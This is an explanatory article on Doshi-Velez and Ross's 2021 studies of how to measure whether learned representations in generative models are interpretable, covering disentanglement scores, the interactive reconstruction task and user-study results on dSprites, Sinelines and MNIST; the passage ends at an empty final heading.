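# Finale Doshi-Velez and Andrew Ross on measuring whether learned representations are interpretable

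## Learned representations, disentanglement and the problem of measuring interpretability

Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies interpretable machine learning, the effort to build models that people can understand. In 2021 she and her doctoral student Andrew Slavin Ross published two papers on how to tell whether the internal variables a model learns from data make sense to people. Ross is the first author of both. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people a model to operate and measured how well they could steer it. In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) proposed scores that a program computes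 without any participants. Both papers fit the larger aim of Ross's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), which was to make neural networks predict for better reasons, partly by "learning representations that better match human concepts".

### Representations and the models that learn them

The *dSprites* dataset (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the vocabulary. It contains 737,280 synthetic black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a single white shape. Five variables, called factors, determine each image: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40 values), x-position and y-position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once. Matthey and colleagues also count colour as a factor, but it is always white, so most people speak of five.

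An image of this kind has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers are enough to draw it. Ross and colleagues call the image an instance, x, and the list of numbers that describes it a representation, z. Each number in the list is a dimension. A generative model turns a representation into an instance, like a panel of five sliders that controls the picture on a screen. The program that drew dSprites is a generative model, and it is easy to understand because its sliders control size, rotation and so on. A learned model starts from the images alone, so its sliders may not control anything a person could name.

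An autoencoder learns a representation by compressing its input. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into five numbers. Another, the decoder, which is the generative model here, turns those numbers back into an image. Training adjusts both networks with the sole objective of making the output resemble the input, so the five numbers can mean almost anything. For example, an autoencoder could store the sum of the sprite's x- and y-positions in one dimension and their difference in another, and still reconstruct the image just as well, because the decoder can undo the arithmetic.

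A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that outputs a probability distribution over representations, q(z|x), for each image, and the decoder has to work from a random draw. Training adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and a fixed prior p(z), which is generally a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. Averaged over images and draws, the VAE maximises

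log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where the left-hand term rewards faithful rebuilding. The prior's independence rubs off a little on the learned dimensions, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, suggest that this is why VAEs sometimes separate factors without anyone asking them to.

The β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1 to encourage more disentanglement, but this reduces image quality. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) found that with β = 60 the model separated the dSprites factors fairly well, but every image it produced was a hazy blob.

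Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out what the extra pressure falls on. Averaged over the data, the KL penalty splits into three parts. One is the mutual information between image and representation, which rebuilding depends on and which one would rather not punish. Another is the distance of each single dimension from its prior. The remaining part is the total correlation,

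TC(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(z₅) )

where q(z) is the distribution of representations over the whole dataset. In words, it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the dimensions and the product of their marginals, meaning the distributions of the dimensions taken one at a time. It is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent and grows as they share information. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues puts the extra weight β on this part alone, on the theory that independent dimensions will tend to be the meaningful ones.

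### Disentanglement and its scores

A representation is disentangled when each dimension matches one ground-truth factor, that is, one of the variables that actually generated the data. It is entangled when dimensions mix several factors, like the sum and difference of positions above. This is an informal idea, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, remark that no formal version of it has won wide acceptance. What the field has is a collection of disentanglement scores, which a program computes by comparing learned dimensions with the known factors of a synthetic dataset. Three of them recur in this literature:

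- The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, takes the dimension that carries the most information about a factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up, divides by the factor's entropy and averages over factors.
- DCI, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness; its disentanglement part trains a predictor of each factor from all dimensions together and measures how far each dimension's importance concentrates on a single factor.
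- The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, from Kumar and colleagues, predicts each factor from one dimension at a time, using a straight line or (for categories) simple thresholds, and averages the lead of the best dimension over the second best.

In a simplified case, the sprite varies only in its x-position and y-position, which are independent Gaussian variables. If one slider sets the x-position and another the y-position, MIG, SAP and DCI are all at or near their maximum of 1. Rotating the pair of dimensions by 45 degrees makes each slider move the sprite along a diagonal, so each dimension explains half the variance of each position. MIG and SAP fall to 0 because the best and second-best dimensions tie, and DCI falls to 0 because both dimensions matter equally to both factors.

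In less tidy cases the scores disagree. SAP and MIG compare dimensions for a given factor, so they can miss a dimension that carries two factors, as Kumar and colleagues concede about SAP. On dSprites, one of Kumar and colleagues' own models beat the β-VAE with β = 60 on an older classifier-based score, 98.7 to 95.7, but lost to it on SAP, 0.19 to 0.55. They moved one dimension at a time, looked at the resulting images, and sided with SAP. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise reports that the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Researchers were therefore already using human judgement, but informally, by looking over their own models. Eastwood and Williams had complained that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate these representations.

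### Why a trained model needs checking at all

Measuring disentanglement would matter much less if some training method reliably produced it. Rotating two latent variables by 45 degrees suggests why that is hard. If the variables are independent standard Gaussians, they remain so after rotation by any angle, and their total correlation remains zero. A decoder that first reverses the rotation will produce exactly the same images, equally often. Neither the images nor the β-TCVAE's penalty therefore favours the variables a person would want over their 45-degree mixtures.

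Locatello and colleagues proved a general version. For any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve that distribution while making every new variable depend on every original one almost everywhere. The proof transforms each factor into a Gaussian, rotates the result, and transforms it back, so it covers uniform factors as well as Gaussian ones. An algorithm given only unlabelled data cannot distinguish the original variables from the new ones, so the disentangled representation is what statisticians call not identifiable.

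The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, so disentanglement may still be possible with inductive biases, meaning assumptions about the model and the data that rule out most of the scrambled alternatives. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list several settings where researchers have proved strong guarantees, for instance when the learner also has auxiliary information or can use the order of the data in time. The methods in common use in 2018 lacked such information, and Locatello and colleagues tested them by training more than 12,000 models, with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A good seed could outweigh a poor penalty setting, and Locatello and colleagues found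 no dependable way to identify the good runs without ground-truth labels.

As the penalties got stronger, the total correlation of randomly drawn representations generally fell, which means their dimensions became more independent, as intended. But total correlation generally rose for the mean of the encoder's distribution, which people normally use as the representation. It seems fair to conclude that we can tell little from the name of the training method about whether a particular model is disentangled, and that somebody has to examine the model itself.

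### Evaluation with people and without them

Doshi-Velez had already written about how to examine models for interpretability in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they complain that evaluation too often rests on knowing it when you see it. They sort evaluations by how much of the real situation each one keeps:

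- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it cheaply and in large numbers.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, and lets some formal property, such as the sparsity of a model, stand in for interpretability.

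Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal stand-ins for human evaluation most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. They also allow these stand-ins for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

Human-grounded studies most often test simulability, which is whether a person can predict what the model will do. In the forward version, a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to give the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In the counterfactual version, the participant sees an input and the model's output and has to say how to change the input to get a different, desired output.

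Ross and colleagues accurately call their measures human-grounded, since their participants were students and crowdworkers and the task was artificial. In this task, called interactive reconstruction, a user adjusts all the sliders until the output matches a target. The researchers describe it as extending simulability from models that classify to models that generate. The task seems closer to counterfactual simulability than to forward simulability, since the user starts with the desired output and has to find the inputs that produce it.

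A program computes Ross and Doshi-Velez's R⁴ scores, without users, by checking how well learned dimensions and ground-truth factors predict each other. Calling these scores functionally-grounded is an interpretation, since the paper does not classify them this way, but they don't seem to fit anywhere else in the 2017 scheme. If this classification is right, then by Doshi-Velez's own condition, someone should first have shown that a high disentanglement score correlates with human understanding.

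In 2021, Ross and colleagues knew of no work that had compared disentanglement scores of any kind with what people find understandable, and their paper starts from this complaint. They also make the practical objection that the scores need ground-truth factors, which real data seldom has. A photograph of a handwritten digit may be labeled with the digit, but it has no label for the slant or thickness of the stroke. The scores are therefore available mainly for synthetic datasets, where the ground-truth factors are known in advance.

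Ross and Doshi-Velez begin with a different complaint, that most disentanglement methods and scores assume the true factors are a flat list of continuous variables, independent of one another and all applicable to every instance. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when factors are dependent. They built representations that recovered every factor perfectly and found that DCI still dropped when one factor was a function of another, and that collecting more samples did not fix this. They constructed their encoders by hand and left out discrete factors, so how often this happens with trained models is an open question. To show that some factors don't apply to every instance, Ross and Doshi-Velez give the example of diabetes, which has types and subtypes. Some of the ways in which patients vary probably exist only within one of these, and such a dimension has no value for a patient without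 the disease. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore arrange dimensions in a tree, where a branch applies only to the instances that belong on it.

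## The interactive reconstruction task and its test on models with known answers

Interactive reconstruction, unlike a disentanglement score, needs only a model, some representations to draw from and a person. Ross and colleagues expected that people who know what each slider does would produce a given picture quickly, while others would have to search for it.

### One question, step by step

For each question, a program draws two representations, z and z′, independently from the same distribution. In the synthetic studies, it drew them from data held out of training. The generative model g turns them into a starting instance x = g(z) and a target x′ = g(z′), and the user sees both. Each continuous dimension of z has a slider, and each categorical dimension has a set of unlabelled radio buttons. Changing a control updates x immediately. The screen also shows the percentage agreement between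 x and x′, which is one minus the distance d(x, x′).

The question ends when d(x, x′) is at most a threshold ε. A user who has actively tried for a time T without success may skip to the next question. Because the target is an output of the model, a perfect solution always exists. Success therefore doesn't depend on how faithfully the model reproduces real data, so a model that drew only circles of different sizes would probably score very well.

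The general definition leaves the distance d, the threshold ε and the time limit T open. Ross and colleagues chose them using small preliminary studies of each dataset. They looked for a d and ε that matched people's sense of "close enough" and set T to roughly twice the median solving time. On the synthetic datasets, ε was 0.1 and T was 30 seconds, and the countdown paused whenever the user did nothing for more than 3 seconds.

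For dSprites, simply counting matching pixels would not work, because most pixels are black in every image. The distance is instead

d(x, x′) = Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σ(|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|)

where the sums run over all pixels. If two crisp shapes do not overlap, d is exactly 1, whether they are one pixel apart or forty. For two identical shapes that do overlap, d is the fraction of each that lies outside the other. A square 20 pixels wide can therefore be at most 2 pixels too far to the left or right.

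### A worked example on Sinelines

Ross and colleagues also built a dataset of their own, Sinelines, to see whether the task works on something other than pictures of objects. Each instance is a curve of 64 points that adds a straight line to a sine wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The slope z₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the intercept z₂ is a standard Gaussian. The amplitude z₃ and the frequency z₄ both follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The phase z₅, which shifts the wave sideways, is uniform between 0 and 2π. The distance between two curves is the share of the 64 points at which they differ by more than 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the curves may differ by that much at no more than 6 points, since 7 out of 64 is about 0.11.

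Suppose a user is working with the true formula and has everything right except the intercept, which is 2 too low. Every point is off by 2, so the distance is 1 and the display shows 0% agreement. As the user raises the intercept, the display stays at 0% for three quarters of the way, then jumps to 100% when the intercept comes within 0.5 of the target. A user who watches only the percentage sees no sign of progress and may well give up on the right slider, but someone who knows that this slider raises and lowers the curve can compare the two curves and solve the question in one movement.

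The percentage climbs more gradually when the error is in the slope, because the gap between the curves grows with t and the points where t is small come into agreement first. In an entangled model, the user may have to move three sliders together just to raise the curve, because each one also tilts or bends it.

People can work without understanding anything by moving each slider until the percentage stops rising. For this reason, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) left out the live distance in *GANSlider*, where 138 people rebuilt images of faces with between one and ten sliders. They noted that some of Ross and colleagues' users had relied on the live distance alone. The flat stretches in the distance slow this strategy but don't rule it out.

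### What the program records

While the user works, the program stores nearly every movement, and Ross and colleagues compute five measures:

- Completion rate is the share of questions that the user solves rather than skips.
- Response time is the average time spent on a question.
- Slide distance is the average total distance that the user moves the sliders per question, in slider widths. Each change of a radio button counts as 1.
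- Error AUC (area under the curve) is the mean squared difference between x and x′, accumulated over the time the user spends trying.
- Rated difficulty is the user's answer, from 1 to 7, to a single question after finishing with a model.

Error AUC combines speed and accuracy. In the Sinelines example, an intercept that is off by 2 gives a mean squared difference of 4, so leaving it there for 10 seconds adds 40 to the total, and leaving it for 2 seconds adds 8. Error AUC also reflects progress that the on-screen percentage doesn't show. Halving the intercept's error cuts the mean squared difference to 1, even though the percentage stays at 0.

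### Reasons for the design, and a task that breaks them

Ross and colleagues justify the design with research on human-computer interaction and learning. They want users to see the whole, unsimplified model because Todd Kulesza and others found that complete and accurate explanations gave people better mental models, even when they were much more complex. They show all dimensions together because, according to John Sweller's cognitive load theory, people understand material by seeing how its elements interact, and explaining interacting elements separately makes them harder to learn.

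They also merge the visualization with the task. Many interpretability studies show the explanation and a multiple-choice question in separate parts of the screen, so a hurried participant can ignore the explanation and guess. In interactive reconstruction, participants can answer only by operating the model. Finally, participants get constant feedback, whereas most comparable studies tell them only occasionally, or never, whether they are correct.

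For comparison, Ross and colleagues devised a single-dimension task that deliberately breaks all four principles. The user sees one instance and says whether one hidden dimension is low, medium or high. Low means the 1st to 5th percentile of that dimension's values, medium the 48th to 52nd, and high the 95th to 99th. Random guessing scores about 33%. The user answers two questions per dimension and learns the right answer after each.

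Help appears in a separate part of the screen, in one of two forms. Exemplars are groups of eight instances for each of the three levels. Traversals are five rows of seven images, each row starting from a different random representation. Within a row, only the dimension in question changes, from low to high. Users can ask for more examples of either kind.

### How to test a test of interpretability

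No model has a known degree of interpretability, so Ross and colleagues assume that a "ground-truth" model, whose sliders control the true factors, is more interpretable than an ordinary autoencoder. They then check whether each task detects the difference. For Sinelines, the ground-truth model is the formula itself. For dSprites, the public repository did not include the original drawing program, so they trained a network to draw the images from the true factors. They also included a VAE, which they expected to fall between the other two models.

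This assumption is close to the one behind disentanglement scores, which is that people understand the true factors. It is hard to dispute for position and size, but perhaps less obvious for the phase of a wave. The test is still informative because a measure can fail it.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) took a different approach and tested whether results on an artificial task predict results on a realistic one. Elena Glassman co-wrote both this paper and the interactive reconstruction paper. The study used a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage of fat. In one experiment, 183 people did the artificial or "proxy" task of predicting the AI's decision from its explanation. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.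 The explanations were either images of similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the proxy-task experiment, 62% of participants preferred the AI that gave examples, but in the experiment with real decisions, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. Accuracy on the proxy task was 64% with either kind of explanation, so it did not predict the difference that appeared when people made real decisions and the AI was wrong. In those cases, 63% of their answers were correct with examples and only 48% with ingredients.

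Ross and colleagues reply that performance on a downstream task "has no explicit correspondence to understanding". They add that researchers often lack access to the real task that motivates their work, so they validate against another proxy and learn only whether one proxy predicts the other.

The point about proxies is fair, since even the food judgements were made-up work for online participants. But the reply leaves open whether people do anything else better with a model they can control well. Buçinca and colleagues found that two sensible tasks with the same explanations can give conflicting results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to generalise from one task, whether or not the other counts as a proxy. They suspect this happens because proxy tasks force people to attend to the explanation, while people making real decisions can ignore it. Interactive reconstruction forces attention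 even more thoroughly, so it is probably a cleaner measure of what people can understand about a model but a worse guide to what they will bother to understand at work.

### The Mechanical Turk study

Ross and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They used three tasks (interactive reconstruction, the single-dimension task with exemplars, and the same task with traversals) on each of two datasets, which made six conditions. They had to recruit 115 people to get 90 participants, 15 per condition, mainly because they excluded people who failed the practice questions for the single-dimension task. Every participant worked with all three models in random order, answering five reconstruction questions or ten single-dimension questions about each.

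The table lists the averages beside each model's DCI disentanglement score. The last column shows the share of correct answers on the single-dimension task with exemplars.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | Completion rate | Rated difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) | Single-dimension correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | .14 | .15 | 6.9 | 55.8 | .61 |
| dSprites | VAE | .40 | .51 | 6.2 | 60.1 | .76 |
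| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | .75 | 4.2 | 23.6 | .75 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | .21 | .34 | 5.9 | 163.5 | .81 |
| Sinelines | VAE | .40 | .63 | 4.1 | 59.6 | .67 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | .83 | 4.0 | 52.0 | .65 |

Completion rates follow the assumed order on both datasets. On dSprites, the average participant solved fewer than one in five questions with the autoencoder and almost four in five with the ground-truth model. DCI gives the same order, but the two measures don't rise proportionally. On dSprites, DCI rises by 0.26 and completion by 36 percentage points from the autoencoder to the VAE, while DCI rises by 0.60 and completion by only 24 points from the VAE to the ground-truth model. Three models per dataset are too few to say much about the shape of this relationship.

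Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments, including later ones on handwritten digits. If no real differences existed, about 22 tests would fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.00011. In the comparison between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model, only completion rate passes this threshold on both datasets (p = 0.0000006 on dSprites and 0.00002 on Sinelines). Rated difficulty passes only on dSprites, and error AUC narrowly misses on both, at 0.0003 and 0.0007. The correction is strict when measures overlap as much as these do, so the error AUC results are still some evidence of a difference. Response time and slide distance give weaker evidence, and on Sinelines they don't differ significantly between the two models even at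 0.05.

The evidence on the VAE is less firm. Its completion rate lies between those of the other two models on both datasets, but none of these differences meets the corrected significance threshold. On dSprites, its error AUC was no better than the autoencoder's, although participants solved more than three times as many questions with the VAE. The choice of measure can therefore change the conclusion about a partly disentangled model, the kind researchers most often need to judge.

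All of these models had five dimensions, so the number of dimensions could not confound the comparison. Dang and colleagues estimated that each additional slider raised the number of user actions by 19%, and found that controlling a model could already become hard with five to ten sliders. When they kept the model fixed and added preview images to the sliders, users took 17% fewer actions, but there was no evidence that they worked faster or more accurately. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used an image-recreation task to compare two interfaces. A score on such a task depends on both the model and the interface. Ross and colleagues could compare models because all of them had the same interface, but a completion rate of 75% would mean little on its own.

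### What users were doing

Before the large study, Ross and colleagues ran a pilot in which three graduate students thought aloud. One student named all five dimensions of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first interactive reconstruction question, but could not say what the sliders were doing with the autoencoder. Another student, working on Sinelines, matched the ground-truth dimensions one after another, but with the autoencoder resorted to adjusting sliders and watching the agreement percentage.

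The student partly understood the VAEs. On Sinelines, the student quickly found one slider for slope and another for vertical position, but struggled with the shape of the wave. On dSprites, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, much like the 45-degree mixture of x- and y-position that MIG and SAP fail on. This confused the student. Ross and colleagues suggest this is why the VAE did worse relative to ground truth on dSprites than on Sinelines, in both difficulty and error AUC, despite a DCI of .40 on each. If so, people find some kinds of entanglement much harder to understand than others with the same DCI score.

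On the single-dimension task, no difference between models passed the corrected significance threshold. On Sinelines, participants got 81% right with the autoencoder and 65% with the true formula (p = 0.003), and they rated the autoencoder easier. A researcher who ran only this task and used the conventional threshold would have wrongly concluded that the autoencoder was more interpretable.

The pilot suggests how this happened. One student first formed hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, then dropped them as irrelevant to the answer. Another matched the instance against the examples by eye. Buçinca and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can make people reason more carefully, so participants on Mechanical Turk probably tried even less to understand the dimensions.

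Visual matching worked well for the Sinelines autoencoder because its examples of high and low values were sometimes so uniform that anyone could see which group an instance belonged to. The true factors were often harder to match. Phase runs in a circle, so the low and high ranges are at most a tenth of a cycle apart, and someone who understood phase perfectly would still have to guess between them. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. A half-turn also leaves a square or an ellipse unchanged, so for two of the three shapes the medium range looks the same as well. Participants scored close to 100% on shape, size and slope, but near 33%, the rate expected from random guessing, on some other factors, especially periodic ones.

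Other factors made each other harder to identify. When the frequency is low, the wave is nearly straight over the visible range, so a change in amplitude looks like a change in slope. When the amplitude is low, changing the frequency has almost no visible effect. The layout of the traversals also affected performance. Participants did badly on x-position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images, but almost perfectly on y-position.

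More recent studies have also found that correct answers don't always show understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people use highlighted regions of time series to predict how a simulated AI would classify each series. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of people to predict another model's outputs. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names, with no explanation or examples of the other model's behaviour.

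Because the single-dimension task breaks all four design principles at once, comparing it with interactive reconstruction can't show which of them matters. The tasks also differ in a way not covered by the principles. The single-dimension task requires the user to recover the hidden number, while interactive reconstruction accepts any setting that produces the right output. If the true phase is near 0, an answer near 2π is badly wrong in the first task but nearly right in the second. This difference alone may explain some of interactive reconstruction's advantage, and a guessing task without periodic factors would have been a stronger baseline.

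## Results on handwritten digits, and whether the task measures understanding

Ross and colleagues first checked the task on synthetic datasets, using models with known answers. They then used it to evaluate models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Apart from the digit labels, MNIST has no ground-truth factors, so a program cannot compute DCI or MIG for it. Interactive reconstruction still works on such data, though its results are harder to verify.

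### The models

Ross and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a VAE, a β-TCVAE (which penalises dependence between dimensions) and two models designed to separate the digit from the style of writing.

One of these, InfoGAN, is a generative adversarial network. It trains a generator, which produces images from random numbers, against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. InfoGAN also rewards the generator when some of its input numbers can be recovered from the image, so that those numbers have visible effects. It uses no labels and learns to separate digit from style only imperfectly.

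The other model is a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. During training, its decoder receives the digit label as an extra categorical dimension, so there is less need for the continuous dimensions to encode the digit. Users choose the digit with radio buttons, which appear alongside the sliders.

All five models had five dimensions (not counting the semi-supervised model's digit selector), and three also had ten-dimensional versions. Participants answered seven questions and could skip one after 45 seconds. The program rounded every pixel to black or white and calculated agreement as the number of pixels white in both images divided by the number white in either. A question counted as solved at 75% agreement.

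### The Mechanical Turk results

Each participant worked with a single model, whereas in the synthetic study everyone had worked with all three models. Ross and colleagues recruited 156 people and kept 105, or 15 per model. The table gives their average results and, for every model except InfoGAN, the mean squared error in rebuilding digits the model had not seen in training.

| Model | Dimensions | Rebuilding error | Completion rate | Rated difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
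|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 15.5 | .38 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 16.2 | .40 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | – | .51 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 25.4 | .62 | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5 | 20.8 | .73 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 7.2 | .35 | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised | 10 | 20.7 | .71 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The order of completion rates is roughly what disentanglement researchers would have predicted, but the statistical support is weaker than on the synthetic data. Between the five-dimensional autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, only the difference in error AUC is significant at the corrected threshold of 0.00011. The differences in completion rate (p = 0.0006) and difficulty (p = 0.001) are not, though they would be convincing in a study with fewer tests.

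Ross and colleagues conclude that methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data, and they believe their study is the first to provide such evidence. The β-TCVAE is the best test of this because it had no labels, but its results are only suggestive. The published means and standard deviations imply p-values of roughly 0.015 for its completion rate against the autoencoder's and 0.05 against the VAE's, both well above the corrected significance threshold. Its average error AUC was slightly worse than the autoencoder's, but a few extreme participants caused this, and the medians (10.5 against 14.5) favour the β-TCVAE.

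The public code for the study, *interactive reconstruction* (2021), trains one network for each method and size. Locatello and colleagues had found that a good random seed could outweigh a poor penalty setting, so a second β-TCVAE trained from a different seed might have done noticeably better or worse. Even with more participants, a comparison of seven particular networks couldn't by itself support general conclusions about the methods behind them.

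Increasing the number of dimensions from five to ten barely changed the average completion rate of either model tested at both sizes. But the autoencoder's error AUC tripled (p = 0.002), and the median number of questions its participants solved fell from three out of seven to one. The semi-supervised model's median rose from five to six. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that extra dimensions do less harm to interpretable models.

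Another reading is that the semi-supervised model hardly used its extra dimensions. Its rebuilding error stayed almost the same (20.8 and 20.7), while the autoencoder's fell by more than half. In a separate study, participants gave four of the ten sliders labels such as "nothing", "ignore" or "no". Users can easily ignore sliders that do nothing once they have found them. The penalty has a real advantage in switching off dimensions the model doesn't need, but that doesn't show that people can handle ten meaningful ones.

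### What people called the sliders

In that separate study, ten computer science students thought aloud while working with the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model in random order. Five students used the five-dimensional versions and five used the ten-dimensional ones. The students could type a label next to each control, and afterwards rated from 1 to 5 whether they had understood what many of the dimensions meant.

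At five dimensions, the semi-supervised model averaged 3.6 on this rating and the autoencoder 1.4. At least four of the five students labeled each of the semi-supervised model's controls, while four of the autoencoder's sliders got one label each and the fifth got none. For the semi-supervised model's digit selector, the students wrote "number", "digit" and "class", and for one of its sliders, "rotate", "rotation", "ccw" (counterclockwise) and "LR skew". They agreed less about another slider, which they called "up", "widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus".

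Students often labelled the β-TCVAE's sliders with digits. Two students described one slider as "6-7" and "7-6?", and two described another as "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob". Each pair had evidently noticed the same change, but it was a change from one digit to another, which suggests that digit and style remained entangled. One student said of this model that people could know what a slider did without having an agreed word for it. Counting labels may therefore underestimate how much people understand.

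None of the ten students found the autoencoder comprehensible, and all found the semi-supervised model more comprehensible. Eight said its continuous sliders were at least partly understandable. Nobody claimed to understand it completely, and at ten dimensions its average rating fell to 2.4.

Students worked differently when they understood a model. With the semi-supervised model, several said they knew which slider to use and which way to move it. With the autoencoder, they fell back on moving a slider until the agreement percentage peaked, then trying another. One student gave up reluctantly after trying hard to work out what the sliders meant. Another found the mindless method less demanding because it left enough attention to hold a conversation. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is why ratings of effort differed less between models than ratings of frustration and understanding did.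 It also makes effort a poor measure of interpretability, because using an incomprehensible model can take little effort once someone stops trying to understand it.

### Understanding, or an easier search

The claim that the task measures understanding has two parts. Doing the task should help people understand a model, if the model is understandable, and understanding the model should help them do the task.

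Students' sense that they understood is weak evidence, since people commonly overestimate how well they can explain things. Ross and colleagues reply that an illusion would not lead different people to write similar labels. They also compared performance on the first three MNIST questions with performance on the last three. Mechanical Turk participants improved most consistently with the semi-supervised model, while those using the autoencoder sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up. The improvement looks like learning, although some of it may have come from participants discovering the digit selector, which the practice questions had not included.

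A serious alternative to the second part is that everyone may search more or less blindly, and some models simply offer fewer images to search through. A random searcher will reach the target sooner with a model that can draw only a few kinds of 4. Ross and colleagues raise this objection and grant that it may partly explain the results. They use rebuilding error to estimate the size of the search space, because a model that rebuilds new images accurately must be able to draw a wide variety of them. On MNIST, the autoencoders have the lowest errors, and so by this estimate the largest search spaces, while the β-TCVAE has the highest error.

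They give two counterexamples. The semi-supervised model has a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8 against 25.4), and therefore a larger space, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, people did best with the exact formula, which has an error of zero. The Sinelines case is stronger because the autoencoder's error there was only 0.6, so the two models could draw nearly the same curves. The size of the space can hardly explain why participants solved more than twice as many questions with the formula.

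On dSprites, however, the rival explanation fits the results as well as understanding does. The errors were 6.5 for the autoencoder, 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the ground-truth model, and completion rates rose in the same order.

Another version of the objection is about the shape of the space rather than its size. Suppose someone moves each slider in turn until agreement stops rising. In a disentangled model, correcting the thickness of a stroke doesn't change its slant, so one or two passes through the sliders may be enough. In an entangled model, each correction disturbs the earlier ones. A person who understood nothing would therefore do better with the disentangled model, and pointing out that its space is just as large would not answer the objection.

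A useful control would be a simple program that follows this strategy. If it ranked the models in the same order as people did, completion rates alone would be weak evidence of understanding. The best evidence against this version comes from the students who reported knowing in advance which way to move a slider. But there were few of them, and they were thinking aloud, which probably encourages people to look for meanings. The recorded slider movements of the Mechanical Turk participants could be a broader test, since people who understand a slider should usually move it the right way on the first try.

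### The digit selector and the excluded participants

The semi-supervised model's result depends heavily on its labels. Anyone can see that the target is a 4 and use the ten digit buttons to remove the largest visible difference between the two images in a few clicks. This takes no insight into the model, because a user can try all ten buttons and keep the best. All ten students mentioned being able to choose the number when they explained why the model was easy. If the question is whether the semi-supervised model's sliders are more understandable than those of the other models, the digit buttons bias the comparison in its favour. They are also a poor counterexample to the search-space objection, since they divide a large space into ten smaller ones.

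InfoGAN also had radio buttons, but its participants solved only 51% of questions, so the buttons probably need to match the digits closely to help much. InfoGAN isn't a clean comparison, though, because its targets came from random draws, while the other models' targets came from real digits that the models had encoded. A fairer test of the sliders would set the correct digit in advance for every model with radio buttons and ask people to match only the style.

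Excluding participants probably biases the results the other way. Ross and colleagues dropped everyone who solved none of the seven questions, partly because some people never noticed the radio buttons and partly to remove those who gave up on very hard models. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder, which means recruiting about 17 people for the first and 36 for the second.

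The rule removes scores of zero, and the hardest model had the most of them. If every excluded person were counted as solving nothing, completion would fall from .71 to about .62 for the semi-supervised model and from .35 to about .15 for the autoencoder, widening the gap from 36 to about 48 percentage points. Some of those people were probably not paying attention rather than unable to do the task, so the true gap may lie between the two. The published figures also compare most of the semi-supervised group with the more capable or persistent minority of the autoencoder group, which undoes some of the benefit of assigning people to models at random.

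People controlled the semi-supervised model far better than the autoencoder, and neither problem changes that broad finding. But the selector weakens the case that disentanglement was the reason.

### Limits of the task and later uses

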